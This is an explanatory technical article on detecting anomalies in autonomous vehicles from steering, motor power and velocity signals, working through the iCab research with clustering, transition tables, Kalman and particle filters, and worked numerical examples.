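# Detecting anomalies in autonomous vehicles from steering, motor power and velocity signals

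## What a vehicle's own signals show

Anomaly detection in an autonomous vehicle means noticing, during a drive, that the vehicle is moving or responding differently from what a model of its normal behaviour predicts. One branch of the field uses internal signals, which are the vehicle's measurements of its own controls and drive, such as front-wheel angle, motor speed and motor power. A monitor predicts these values a moment ahead and raises an alarm when the measurements differ too much from the predictions. Researchers in Genoa and Madrid tested this method in 2019 and 2020 on iCab, a golf cart converted to drive itself around a campus. Since then, other groups have collected much larger records from buses, trucks and production cars.

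### Steering angle, motor speed and motor power

The steering angle is the angle between the front wheels and the long axis of the vehicle. Production cars often report the angle of the steering wheel instead, which is many times larger. Motor speed is measured in revolutions per minute, and some papers call it "rotor velocity", after the part of an electric motor that turns. Dividing it by the gear ratio and multiplying by the circumference of the wheel gives the road speed, provided the tyres grip. Motor power is the rate at which the motor draws energy from the battery. It equals voltage times current, so a 36-volt motor drawing 25 amperes uses 900 watts.

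A good record includes both the commands a vehicle receives and its responses to them. *State-Space Modelling and Analysis* (2026), a control-engineering text with a low-speed autonomous vehicle among its examples, treats the steering command as the input and the actual steering angle as a state that follows it, with a lag set by the steering controller's time constant. If that constant is 0.2 seconds, the wheels complete about 63% of a requested change in the first 0.2 seconds and about 95% in 0.6 seconds. A worn steering motor might take twice as long. The command and the final angle would then both look normal, and the wear would show only in the longer delay between them.

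In most road vehicles, these signals travel over the CAN bus (Controller Area Network), shared wiring on which the vehicle's control units broadcast short messages. *Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle CAN Networks* (Ghadi and Mohd, 2026) describes it as still the core of communication inside modern vehicles. One car can have several such buses. *EV CAN*, a page on the hobbyist Car Hacking Wiki, lists the electric Nissan Leaf's motor inverter on one bus and its steering angle sensor on another, with a gateway joining the two. NVIDIA's DriveOS software has standard entries for steering angle, steering rate, car speed, the speed of each wheel, and yaw rate (how fast the vehicle's heading changes).

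Outsiders can often read this traffic, though it takes some work. *OpenLKA* (2025), a dataset on lane-keeping systems, contains data logged from production cars through the diagnostic port at 10 and 100 readings a second. For car models without a usable public guide to decoding the messages, the researchers had to work out which message carried which signal, partly by watching the data while the car performed a known action.

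Cameras and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) record the vehicle's surroundings, while signals such as steering and motor power describe the vehicle itself. In *Self-awareness in intelligent vehicles*, Kanapram, Marin-Plaza and colleagues (2020) use terms from physiology for this distinction. They call steering, power and rotor velocity "proprioceptive", like the sense of where one's own limbs are, and position "exteroceptive". Position belongs in the second group because its coordinates are relative to the surroundings, and the vehicle usually gets them from satellites, lidar or cameras.

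A vehicle's internal signals consist of a few numbers, compared with millions of pixels from a camera, and fog or darkness does not degrade them. However, a monitor that uses only these signals cannot observe the road ahead. If a pedestrian steps out, the steering and motor signals do not reflect this until the vehicle reacts, so an alarm about an event outside the vehicle always comes after the reaction.

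### How physics ties the signals together

At low speed a simple geometric rule, the kinematic bicycle model, links steering to turning. It merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points. The yaw rate is then

$$\dot{\psi} = \frac{v \tan\delta}{L}$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\delta$ the steering angle and $L$ the wheelbase, the distance between the axles. Take a small vehicle with a 2-metre wheelbase at 2 m/s, a brisk walk, with the front wheels at 10 degrees. The tangent of 10 degrees is 0.176, so the heading changes by 0.176 radians per second, or about 10 degrees per second. The vehicle traces a circle of 11 metres' radius and would close it in 36 seconds. If a gyroscope on board measures 5 degrees per second instead, then the front tyres are sliding, or one of the instruments is wrong.

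*Learning Model Predictive Control for Competitive Autonomous Racing* (2020) gives a slightly longer version of the rule, with the speed taken at the centre of gravity. For the vehicle above, the two versions differ by less than 1%. The rule ignores mass and tyre forces, so it fails at racing speeds. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (2018) compares the bicycle model with a far more detailed simulation and finds it valid while sideways acceleration stays below $0.5\mu g$, half the friction coefficient times gravity. On dry tarmac, with $\mu$ around 0.8, that limit is 3.9 m/s². The example vehicle reaches only 0.35 m/s² in its turn, and could go up to about 24 km/h at the same steering angle before the rule became doubtful. On ice, with $\mu$ near 0.1, the limit is 0.49 m/s², and the vehicle is already close to it at walking pace.

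Power follows from force and speed:

$$P = (F_{\text{roll}} + F_{\text{accel}} + F_{\text{slope}})\,v + \text{losses}$$

If the vehicle weighs 600 kg and rolling resistance is 1.5% of its weight, a plausible round figure, keeping it rolling at 2 m/s on flat ground takes about 88 newtons of force, or roughly 180 W of power. Accelerating at 0.5 m/s² takes another 300 newtons, or 600 W at that speed. The total at the wheels is 780 W, and a drive that loses a fifth of its energy would draw about 975 W from the battery. Climbing a 5% slope at a constant 2 m/s adds 590 W, almost the same as the acceleration.

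Power and velocity need to be watched together because similar power readings can have different causes. A reading of 780 W at the wheels is unremarkable by itself. If the speed is rising, the vehicle is pulling away from a standstill or a corner. If the speed is constant and the road is flat, something is resisting the motion, perhaps a dragging brake. Automatic speed control makes this second pattern common. *Global and Local Path Planning Study in a ROS-Based Research Platform* (Marin-Plaza, Hussein and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller on iCab that reads the current velocity and adjusts the drive to the rear-wheel motor. Such a controller compensates for extra resistance, so the power rises while the speed stays near its target.

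*Deep Learning-Based Analysis of Power Consumption in Gasoline, Electric, and Hybrid Vehicles* (2025) reports a method that predicts power consumption on real roads from a vehicle's dynamic signals alone. The researchers also logged battery voltage, current and charge, but only for comparison.

### What counts as an anomaly

Here, an anomaly is a mismatch between the states a model predicts and what the sensors currently observe, which Kanapram and colleagues call a dynamic anomaly. The difference between the two is the residual. If the model predicts that the motor will draw 780 W and it draws 1,100 W, the residual is 320 W, and someone has to decide whether that is large enough to count as an anomaly.

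The same minute of driving can therefore be normal under one model and anomalous under another trained on different data. This is why an unfamiliar manoeuvre, the first of four common causes, can register as an anomaly. A vehicle that only circled a building in training will produce unseen dynamics, meaning patterns of motion or control absent from the training data, the first time it swerves around a parked van, even if it has no fault and the swerve is flawless.

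An anomaly can come from a fault, such as a flat tyre, a failing bearing or a steering sensor that has slipped two degrees. An attacker with access to the CAN bus can produce the same readings, for example by sending forged speed messages. Sometimes the vehicle and its software are sound but the environment or the load has changed. Marin-Plaza and colleagues mention that tyre pressure, the number of passengers and the state of the battery shift a vehicle's behaviour away from its nominal model. With the figures above, one 75 kg passenger adds about 75 W to the power needed for that same acceleration, and a monitor trained on an empty vehicle would register the difference.

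Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Sources of Sensor Data Anomalies for Autonomous Vehicles*, also list four sources, but divide them differently: component faults, sensor faults, cyber-attacks and failure to adapt to the external environment. They have no separate category for unfamiliar manoeuvres. This makes sense for a taxonomy organised around safety risks in the vehicle, since an unfamiliar manoeuvre may reveal only a gap in the training data. But for a monitor that learns from a few normal drives, unfamiliar manoeuvres may well be the most frequent cause of anomalies. Zhao and colleagues also warn that symptoms and sources do not correspond one to one. A hill, a soft tyre, a heavy passenger or a forged message could explain excess motor power equally well, and the signal alone is often not enough to identify the cause.

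An anomaly also does not have to be dangerous. In a companion paper on iCab, *Self-Awareness In Intelligent Vehicles*, Kanapram, Marin-Plaza and colleagues (2020) had a pedestrian cross in front of the vehicle, which correctly stopped and waited. The output of the monitors that included motor power rose sharply, marking the stop as abnormal. It fit the definition above because no training lap included a stop.

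The monitor can also miss real danger, which is worse. If the vehicle fails to detect the pedestrian and continues at its usual speed along its usual line, steering, speed and power all match their predictions. The residuals stay near zero, and the monitor raises no alarm even though the vehicle is on a collision course. Similarly, if the vehicle took a blind corner too fast on every recorded lap, that speed counts as normal. An alarm from internal signals is evidence that the vehicle's behavior is unfamiliar. How well this indicates danger depends on what the training drives contained and on what other systems on the vehicle monitor the road.

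### From hand-set limits to learned models

The older way to monitor a vehicle is to give each signal a permitted range, so that motor power above 1,500 W, for example, triggers a warning. This catches a short circuit but misses a draw of 780 W at a steady speed on flat ground, which is abnormal but well inside the range. An engineer can add a condition that power must stay below 300 W when speed is constant, but that condition then needs exceptions for slopes and passengers. Kanapram and colleagues describe the result as huge nested conditions that are very difficult to track. In a companion paper, they add that the approach tends to hit a dead end in big projects, where engineers cannot reuse the rules, and that it can miss very short excursions from the normal range.

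*Artificial Intelligence Based Predictive Maintenance for Electric Buses* (2025) uses CAN records from five buses. The record of one bus held 902 variables, stored every second for about twenty months. Setting a normal range for each variable by hand is tedious but possible. Rules for how the variables should move together are much harder to set, because 902 variables form more than 400,000 pairs. Even the simple ranges would produce about 78 false alarms in 24 hours of running if each one tripped by chance on one reading in a million.

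*EngineAD* (Hojjati, Roth and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of truck engine faults, distinguishes single readings that are abnormal on their own, readings that are wrong only in their context, and whole sequences that depart from the usual pattern. A fixed range on one signal can catch the first kind, but it can't catch the other two until someone writes the context into the rule, which is how nested rules start. Fixed limits remain useful as a last check, and iCab has a software module that tests velocity messages against them before they reach the motor.

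The Genoa and Madrid groups pursued an alternative called self-awareness, a term long used in psychology and philosophy. *Learning Multi-Modal Self-Awareness Models for Autonomous Vehicles from Human Driving* (Ravanbakhsh, Baydoun and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a system's ability to recognise and predict its own state, its possible actions, and the effects of those actions on itself and its environment. A person first drives the vehicle through its manoeuvres. An algorithm then learns from the recordings how the measurements normally evolve, so nobody has to specify a permitted range for each signal. On later drives, the software compares its predictions with what happens.

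Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split the learned knowledge into two layers. The shared layer is built on the vehicle's position, which a bystander could also measure, and the private layer is built on data that only the vehicle has, in their case video from its own camera. Steering and motor power are also private data, and Kanapram and colleagues learned from those. They also sorted self-awareness by what it monitors: hardware such as sensors and processors, software problems such as delays and lost messages, and behaviour, meaning how the vehicle performs its current task. Monitoring steering and power belongs mainly to behaviour, although a hardware fault will often affect behaviour too.

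Replacing hand-set limits with a learned model makes alarms harder to explain. An engineer can read a hand-set limit, argue about it, and trace an alarm to the exact line of code that raised it. A learned model has no such line, and it covers only the range of driving in its training data.

The range of driving a model must cover depends on what it describes. A route model describes how the signals change as the vehicle carries out a known task on a known route, so it flags a left turn where the route has none, even if the vehicle executes the turn well. A physics model describes how the vehicle responds to any command on any route, so it does not flag that turn, but it does flag a vehicle that steers left and keeps going straight.

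### Internal signals in the wider literature

Most public discussion of anomalies in self-driving concerns things outside the vehicle, such as a mattress on the motorway or a pedestrian in costume. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll et al., 2022) surveys research on natural, external anomalies in camera, lidar and radar data, excluding sensor faults and adversarial attacks. Research on the vehicle's own data is also a large field. For *Systematic Review* (2024), Solaas and colleagues screened 2,160 articles on anomaly detection in connected and autonomous vehicles and kept 203. The most common methods were neural networks and the one-class support vector machine, an algorithm that draws a boundary around normal data. Some research on the vehicle's own data doesn't concern steering or motor power. Ghadi and Mohd, for example, survey research on detecting intruders' messages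 on the CAN bus.

Most of the models that Solaas and colleagues reviewed were trained on data recorded from real vehicles in operation, but researchers often injected the faults and attacks into the data artificially.

Injected anomalies can be much easier to find than real ones, which is partly why Hojjati and colleagues built their dataset. They recorded 25 trucks of the same make and model for six months, and technicians labelled early signs of engine trouble using sensor traces and maintenance reports. A simple clustering method, trained separately on each truck's healthy data, had an F1 score of 0.93 on one truck and 0.21 on another. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed faults and false alarms. Some of the difference may come from F1 itself, which also depends on the share of each truck's test data that was faulty. Hojjati and colleagues attribute the difference to the faults,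 which on some trucks were very subtle or hard to tell from normal running.

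## Recording normal drives and learning the route

The iCab monitors learned normal behaviour from four laps around a building, probably about six minutes of driving, whereas the truck dataset covers six months. An algorithm can learn one route quite thoroughly from a recording as short as the iCab's, but the recording leaves out nearly everything else a vehicle might do.

### The vehicles and their laps

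Universidad Carlos III in Madrid has two electric vehicles called iCabs (short for Intelligent Campus Automobile). Each carries a 16-layer lidar with a 360-degree view, a stereo camera, encoders that measure its motion and controls, and two computers. To collect normal data, Kanapram and colleagues sent both vehicles around a square building in convoy. The leader drove anticlockwise along a rectangular path of 38 by 33 metres. The follower received the leader's path over a network and kept a set distance behind. GPS worked badly between the buildings, so the vehicles tracked their position with lidar odometry, which compares successive lidar scans to work out how far the vehicle has moved.

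The four laps produced 3,200 samples for each pair of signals, or 800 per lap. The rectangle's perimeter is 142 metres, so the samples are about 18 centimetres apart on average. Ravanbakhsh, Baydoun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Self-Awareness for Autonomous Vehicles*, recorded the position of a human-driven iCab every 110 milliseconds. If the convoy's signals were recorded at the same rate, each lap took 88 seconds at an average of 1.6 m/s, about walking pace.

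Kanapram and colleagues trained a separate model on each of four pairs of signals: steering and power, velocity and power, steering and velocity, and, for comparison, the two position coordinates. All four took about 56 seconds to train. *Dynamic Bayesian Approach for decision-making in Ego-Things* (Kanapram, Campo and colleagues, 2019) used seven models trained on the perimeter route: one on steering, velocity and power together, one on each pair, and one on each signal alone. *Dynamic Bayesian Collective Awareness Models for a Network of Ego-Things* (Thekke Kanapram, Marchese and colleagues, 2020) combined the signals of both vehicles in one model of the whole convoy. Each sample held four numbers, such as two steering angles and two power readings.

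### Preparing the signals

A sample combines values that different devices measured at the same moment, so the devices' clocks must agree. In their companion paper, Kanapram and colleagues set the clocks of both vehicles with Chrony, a tool for the Network Time Protocol, which corrects computer clocks over a network. They then merged the two records in timestamp order. They mention nanosecond synchronisation, which is finer than this protocol normally achieves and may refer to the resolution of the timestamps. At walking pace, a clock error of 10 milliseconds hardly matters because the vehicle moves less than 2 centimetres in that time. But with an error of half a second, power would seem to change half a second before or after the wheels turned, and the model would learn this false delay as normal.

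The next step is to put the signals on a common scale. In the companion paper, all values lie between 0 and 1. The usual formula for this is

$$x' = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

Clustering algorithms compare samples by distance, which depends on the units. In raw numbers, a difference of 100 watts counts five times as much as a difference of 20 degrees, although 20 degrees of steering separates driving straight from a sharp turn and one extra passenger may account for the 100 watts.

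The minimum and maximum used for scaling have to come from the training laps and stay fixed on later drives. If the software recalculated them for each drive, a vehicle that used twice its normal power throughout would look normal after scaling. With fixed limits, unusual values can fall outside the 0 to 1 range. For example, if steering ran from −20 to 0 degrees in training, an angle of +20 degrees becomes 2.

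The software then adds the rate of change of each signal:

$$\dot{x}_k = \frac{x_k - x_{k-1}}{\Delta t}$$

Here $k$ is the sample index and $\Delta t$ is the time between samples. Only the rate distinguishes opposite movements that share the same value. For example, a steering angle of −10 degrees occurs both when the vehicle enters a left turn and when it leaves one.

The Genoa and Madrid groups get the rates of change from a Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts a signal and then corrects the prediction with the measurement. The starting filter assumes that the signal stays constant apart from small random noise. This prediction is constantly wrong on a moving vehicle, and dividing its error by the time step gives the rate of change. Kanapram and colleagues stop at the first derivative because their model depends only on the previous time step.

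Rates of change are noisier than the readings they are calculated from. If each power reading can be off by 5 watts, the difference between two readings can be off by 10 watts, so a rate calculated over 0.11 seconds can be off by about 91 watts per second.

### What normal drives should contain

Normal data should cover every condition in which the vehicle ought to run without an alarm. For a monitor of steering and power, these include speed, the number of passengers, slopes, weather and the state of the battery. A 5% slope adds 590 watts to the power the example vehicle needs at 2 m/s. Driving at the same speed into a 10 m/s wind takes about 260 watts to overcome air drag, assuming a drag area of about 1.5 m², which is plausible for an open cart. That is more than the 180 watts needed for rolling on flat ground. On a rectangular route, the same wind pushes the vehicle along on the opposite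 side. A battery loses voltage as it empties, so the motor needs more current for the same power. Supplying 900 watts takes 25 amperes at 36 volts and 28 amperes at 32 volts. Measurements of current will therefore drift more over the day than measurements of power.

Six minutes of consecutive laps cannot include both a cold morning and a hot afternoon, or both a full battery and a nearly empty one. This is acceptable in an experiment that tests the same vehicle in the same place, but would not be for a vehicle in daily service. Three levels for each of the five conditions above give 243 combinations, and driving four 88-second laps of each would take about 24 hours. That would be feasible for a campus shuttle, but a car on public roads encounters far more than five kinds of variation, most of which nobody can schedule.

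Training on a wider range of drives also makes the monitor less sensitive. If the training laps include both an empty vehicle and one with four passengers, an extra 300 watts during acceleration counts as normal, so the model can miss a dragging brake that adds 200 watts. It is better to record the load and the slope as additional signals, so the model can compare a full vehicle with other full vehicles.

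Another option is to keep updating the model during the drive. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) describes a test of this on a JetRacer, a small racing robot, with and without a 2 kg payload. The algorithm needs no data collected in advance. It continually re-estimates a set of possible vehicle models and reduces the weight of old data by 1% per step, so a sample from 100 steps ago counts about 37% as much as the newest. Such a model can adapt to a change of load, but a monitor based on it would also adapt to a fault that worsened slowly.

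Faults in the training data are harder to handle because the algorithm cannot independently check that the drives were normal. If a brake dragged on all four laps, the model learns the extra power as part of the normal pattern, so the monitor never reports the fault and may raise an alarm after a mechanic repairs the brake. If the brake dragged on only one lap, the model learns two versions of each stretch and treats both as normal.

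Brief faults can do damage too. If power normally ranges from 200 to 900 watts and one faulty reading of 5,000 watts gets into the record, that reading sets the maximum for the scaling and squeezes all the normal power readings into 15% of the scale. Steering will then dominate every distance the clustering algorithm calculates, even though the other 3,199 samples are correct.

One way to check the recorded laps for faults is to train the model on three laps, measure its prediction error on the fourth, and repeat this with each lap left out in turn. This should reveal a fault on a single lap but will miss one present on every lap. Finding that kind of fault requires inspecting the vehicle before recording or comparing the recorded signals with what physics predicts.

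### Clustering with growing neural gas

The prepared data form a cloud of points. To divide it into kinds of behaviour, the Genoa and Madrid groups use growing neural gas (GNG), a clustering algorithm that Bernd Fritzke published in 1995. GNG places cluster centres, or nodes, among the samples and links neighbouring nodes:

1. Start with two nodes at random positions.
2. Take one sample and find the two nodes nearest to it.
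3. Move the nearest node a small part of the way towards the sample, and move the nodes linked to it by a smaller amount.
4. Add the squared distance between the sample and the nearest node to that node's running error.
5. Link the two nearest nodes, or renew the link if they already have one. Delete links that have gone too long without renewal, and nodes that have no links left.
6. After a set number of samples, find the node with the largest error and add a new node between it and its worst-fitting neighbour.
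7. Repeat from step 2 until a stopping rule applies.

New nodes therefore appear where the existing ones fit the data badly. Each finished cluster has a mean, its typical value, and a covariance, which describes how widely its samples spread in each direction. A few samples far from everything else produce a large error, so even a rare fault in the training data can get its own node in step 6.

Kanapram and colleagues chose GNG mainly because, unlike k-means, it does not need the number of clusters in advance. With a self-organising map, the user has to fix the size of the node layout beforehand. They also considered DBSCAN, which looks for dense groups of samples and can find clusters of any shape, but it can fail when data are sparse or vary in density. Driving data vary in density, with hundreds of nearly identical samples on each straight and a handful spread along each movement of the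 wheels.

GNG is only partly more convenient, because the user no longer chooses the number of clusters but still has to choose when to stop the algorithm. *Vehicle localization in an explainable dynamic Bayesian network framework for self-aware agents* (Slavic, Zontone and colleagues, 2025) calls this choice a major problem. With too few clusters, GNG might merge the samples in which the wheels turn left at 20 degrees per second with those in which they return at the same speed. The average rate would then be zero, and the model would predict that turning wheels will stay where they are. With too many clusters, each contains only a few samples, and the model starts to memorise individual laps.

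Slavic and colleagues work with positions and camera images, and choose a middle level of clustering. They run the clustering through many levels and measure how much position, velocity and image content vary within the clusters at each one. Velocity and image content should vary little, so that predictions are accurate, but each cluster should cover as large an area as possible. All three measures fall as clusters are added and then level off. For each measure, they find the level where it has dropped to a chosen threshold, for example to within 25% of its total fall, and then average the three cluster counts. If the counts were 18, 24 and 30, they would pick the level with about 24 clusters. A person still has to choose the threshold, though they expect a range of values to give acceptable results.

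The rest of the method does not depend on GNG. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues instead used a self-organising map on iCab's positions and velocities, which divided the perimeter route into 115 regions.

### Letters and words

Kanapram and colleagues run GNG twice for each pair of signals. For steering and power, the first run clusters the values $(s, p)$ and the second clusters their rates of change $(\dot{s}, \dot{p})$. They call each cluster a letter. Each sample gets one letter for its values and one for its rates, and the two letters make a word, which stands for one kind of behaviour, such as "wheels straight and not moving".

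As a simplified example, suppose software samples steering and power ten times a second while a vehicle drives around a square. On each side, the vehicle goes straight for 14 seconds, takes 1 second to turn its wheels 20 degrees to the left, holds them there for 4 seconds, and takes 1 second to straighten them. Left angles are negative, as in the iCab data. Power is 200 watts on the straight and rises to 300 watts in the turn. The lap takes 80 seconds and gives 800 samples, the same number as a real iCab lap.

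Suppose GNG finds three letters for the values (straight, half turned and fully turned) and three for the rates (steady, moving left and moving back). A real run would probably cut the movements of the wheels into more pieces. The lap then has four words:

| Word | Steering and power | Rates of change | Samples per lap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0°, 200 W | 0°/s, 0 W/s | 560 |
| Turning in | −10°, 250 W | −20°/s, +100 W/s | 40 |
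| Holding the turn | −20°, 300 W | 0°/s, 0 W/s | 160 |
| Straightening | −10°, 250 W | +20°/s, −100 W/s | 40 |

"Turning in" and "straightening" have the same letter for values and differ only in their rates, while "straight" and "holding the turn" have the same rates.

Three letters of each kind could form nine words, but only four occur on this lap. The iCab papers differ on what to do with the other five. Thekke Kanapram and colleagues build words from letters that are active at the same time. In their work on seven sets of signals, Kanapram and colleagues define the dictionary as all possible combinations. Keeping only the words that occurred seems the better choice for a monitor, because the training laps don't show what should follow an unused word, and its appearance on a later drive is itself a sign of something new.

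### Counting what follows what

The software goes through the training laps again, labels every sample with its word, and counts how often each word follows each other word. It then divides each count by the total for the current word to get the transition probability. Four laps of the example contain 16 straights of 140 samples each, or 2,240 samples. The next word is "turning in" for 16 of these samples, so the probability of that transition is 16/2,240, or about 0.007. In the table below, each row is the current word and each column is the next one.

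| | Straight | Turning in | Holding the turn | Straightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Straight** | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| **Turning in** | 0 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 0 |
| **Holding the turn** | 0 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.025 |
| **Straightening** | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 |

The wheels never pointed right during training, so no value letter lies near +20 degrees. The model therefore has no word for a right turn, and the table has no row or column for one. The real vehicle's recordings have the same gap. Thekke Kanapram and colleagues note that they contain only left-hand curves, with steering near zero on the straights and negative in the corners. A right turn is unseen dynamics to this model, even though it is ordinary driving.

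The table does not account for how long the vehicle has been driving straight. It gives a 0.993 chance of continuing straight whether the straight has lasted one second or fourteen. If the vehicle misses its corner and drives on for six more seconds, the table puts the chance of that at about 65%, so the missed corner does not look unusual. The table also gives a left turn the same probability after five seconds as after fourteen.

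Ravanbakhsh and colleagues solve this with separate transition tables for different lengths of time spent in the current cluster, and Slavic and colleagues do the same. In the example, the probability of turning is then zero before 14 seconds, and the probability of continuing straight is zero after that. On the real route, the straights have two lengths and the laps vary a little, so these limits would be less sharp.

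### A motion model for each word

Words and transitions describe the order of events. To predict actual numbers, each word also has a simple equation of motion:

$$X_{k+1} = A X_k + B U + w_k$$

For steering and power, $X_k$ is a list of four numbers at time step $k$: the two values and their two rates of change. $U$ contains the two typical rates for the current word, which are the means of its rate cluster. The last term, $w_k$, is random noise with a mean of zero, and it allows for the fact that no two laps are identical. $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices:

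$$A = \begin{bmatrix} I & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} I\,\Delta t \\ I \end{bmatrix}$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged, and $\Delta t$ is the time between samples. $A$ keeps the old values and drops the old rates. The upper half of $B$ adds the typical rate times $\Delta t$ to each value, and the lower half sets the new rate to the typical rate.

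During "turning in", the steering angle typically changes by −20 degrees per second and the power by +100 watts per second. If the angle is −6 degrees and the power is 230 watts, the model predicts −8 degrees and 240 watts for the next sample, 0.1 seconds later.

This form of $B$ comes from Ravanbakhsh and colleagues. The feature-based paper by Kanapram and colleagues gives a different one, with zeros in the upper half and $I\,\Delta t$ in the lower half, which doesn't work. In the example, it predicts that steering and power will stay at −6 degrees and 230 watts, and it gives their rates as −2 and +10 instead of −20 and +100. Every word would predict unchanged values, just like the starting filter. This is probably a misprint, since the paper describes $U$ as the velocity within a cluster, but with this $B$, $U$ would have no effect on the predicted steering and power.

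Each equation is linear, so within one word the signals can only change at a steady rate. The model can approximate a curve with a series of straight pieces by switching between words, and more clusters make the pieces shorter.

The equations hold only near the data they came from. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues set a limit at the average distance between neighbouring clusters plus three standard deviations. Beyond that limit, the filter sets $U$ to zero and predicts no change. In the simplified lap, the two distances between neighbouring value letters are both 0.71 after scaling, so their standard deviation is zero and the limit is also 0.71. A right turn at +20 degrees and 300 watts is 1.41 from the nearest letter, twice the limit.

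The words, transition probabilities and motion models form a dynamic Bayesian network (DBN), a probabilistic model that links hidden states and measurements from one time step to the next. The hidden states are the current word and the true signal values, which the sensors measure with some error.

### A task on a route

The finished model describes one task, and what it has learned about that task depends on the signals. Thekke Kanapram and colleagues point out that location plays no role in their steering and power model, which separates straight driving from curves wherever they occur. If the vehicle drove anticlockwise around another building of the same size, this model would detect little wrong, whereas a model trained on positions would immediately detect that the vehicle was in the wrong place. If the vehicle drove its usual route clockwise, the steering and power model would fit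 the straights but none of the corners.

Newer work from the same groups keeps this basic design but applies it to other sensors. Slavic and colleagues cluster position, velocity and camera images together so that a vehicle can later find its position from video alone. They state that training and testing must take place in the same environment, and give the example of a robot that always patrols the same building. Alemaw's doctoral thesis at both universities, *Imitation learning in multi-sensor self-aware autonomous systems* (2025), applies a modified GNG to position and action data. One of its datasets contains five runs of one iCab overtaking the other, with three for training, one for validation and one for testing.

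In *LiDAR-based Dynamic Blockage Prediction*, Memon, Krayani and colleagues (2026) apply the method to a public street in Arizona, where a stationary lidar tracks passing traffic. They train a separate model for each tracked vehicle, and a word now means a combination of the clusters that different vehicles occupy at the same time. For a new track, the software selects the stored model whose clusters are closest to it. A library of such models could cover several routes if someone has recorded each one. They also add artificial clusters for places where one vehicle hides another from the lidar. The model predicted a familiar blockage with few errors, but when a blockage lasted half a second longer than the one in the training data, the model marked the extra time as abnormal.

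## Scoring new data against the learned model

On a new drive, the monitor has about a tenth of a second per sample to predict the next values of steering and power, compare them with the measurement and turn the difference into a score. The iCab monitors do this with a Markov jump particle filter (MJPF). In an MJPF, a particle filter estimates which word the vehicle is in, and a Kalman filter predicts the signals for each candidate word.

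### The Kalman filter

A Kalman filter estimates a quantity, such as the true steering angle, by combining a prediction with a noisy reading. It stores a best estimate $\hat{x}$ and a variance $P$, which is the square of the estimate's typical error. Stamatelis and Alexandropoulos (2025), in *Filtering Jump Markov Systems with Partially Known Dynamics*, give the general equations. For a single signal they reduce to three steps:

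1. **Predict.** Move the estimate at the current word's typical rate $u$, and add the variance $Q$ that an imperfect motion model contributes: $\hat{x}^- = \hat{x} + u\,\Delta t$ and $P^- = P + Q$.
2. **Compare.** Subtract the prediction from the reading $z$ to get the residual: $r = z - \hat{x}^-$.
3. **Correct.** Move the estimate part of the way towards the reading: $\hat{x} = \hat{x}^- + K r$, where $K = P^-/(P^- + R)$ and $R$ is the variance of the sensor's noise. The variance then shrinks to $(1-K)P^-$.

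In the simplified lap from the previous section, the wheels turn left at 20 degrees per second during "turning in". If the estimate is −6 degrees, $P$ and $Q$ are both 0.5, and $R$ is 1, the filter predicts −8 degrees with a variance of 1, so the prediction and the sensor each have a typical error of 1 degree. If the sensor then reads −7 degrees, the residual is 1 degree, $K$ is 0.5 and the new estimate is −7.5 degrees. If the sensor's typical error were 3 degrees instead, $K$ would be 0.1 and the new estimate would be −7.9 degrees.

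This works as long as the rate is right. If the wheels stop at −6 degrees and the filter keeps using a rate of 20 degrees per second, its predictions are off by 2 degrees, then 3, then 3.5, and the error settles near 4. Something other than the filter therefore has to choose the word.

### The particle filter

A particle filter represents uncertainty with many weighted guesses, called particles. *Particle Filters* (Elfring, Torta and van de Molengraft, 2021) uses the running example of a robot locating itself on a map, where each of 500 particles is one possible position and heading. At every step, the filter moves each particle according to the motion model, with some random noise. It then calculates what the robot would measure from each particle's position and heading, and gives more weight to particles whose expected measurements match the real ones.

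The weight soon concentrates on one particle. In one simulated run with 500 particles, a single particle held about half the total weight after the first measurement and practically all of it from the fifth step on, so the other 499 contributed almost nothing. The filter corrects this by resampling. It draws 500 new particles from the old set, with each particle's chance of being drawn proportional to its weight, and then makes the weights equal again. This copies high-weight particles and tends to remove low-weight ones. If the motion model adds very little noise, however, the copies stay almost identical and the whole set can collapse onto one point.

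Particles suit the choice of word because they can be divided among several words. If the vehicle is probably still turning in but may already be holding the turn, 45 of 50 particles can be in the first word and 5 in the second. A single Kalman filter cannot represent this split because it produces a single bell curve.

### One cycle of the MJPF

In the MJPF, every particle carries a word and its own Kalman filter. Suppose that all 50 particles are in "turning in" and that the wheels have just reached −20 degrees, with power at 300 watts. Prediction and sensor have typical errors of 1 degree and 5 watts. The next cycle goes as follows:

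1. **Sample the next word.** The transition table gives a 0.9 chance of staying in "turning in" and a 0.1 chance of "holding the turn", so about 45 particles stay and 5 switch.
2. **Predict the signals.** The 45 particles predict −22 degrees and 310 watts, and the 5 predict −20 degrees and 300 watts.
3. **Compare with the measurement.** The sensors read −20 degrees and 300 watts. The 45 particles are off by 2 degrees and 10 watts, and the 5 are exactly right.
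4. **Reweight the guesses.** This measurement is only 0.135 times as likely under "turning in" as under "holding the turn". The 45 particles now count for 6.1 and the 5 for 5, which raises the share of "holding the turn" from 10% to 45%.
5. **Correct and resample.** Each Kalman filter corrects its estimate, and the particle filter draws a new set, with about 28 particles in "turning in" and 22 in "holding the turn".

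If the next reading is also −20 degrees and 300 watts, the share of "holding the turn" reaches about 99%.

The filter can only evaluate words that at least one particle has sampled. On the straight, the table gives "turning in" a probability of 0.007 per sample, so when the vehicle begins an ordinary corner, there is a 70% chance that none of the 50 particles has sampled it. The predictions are then wrong until one does. Using separate tables for different lengths of time in a word largely fixes this, and adding particles also helps. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried 5, 25 and 50 particles on iCab's positions and measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal sample scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. For an emergency stop, the AUC was 85.1%, 93.0% and 96.1%, respectively.

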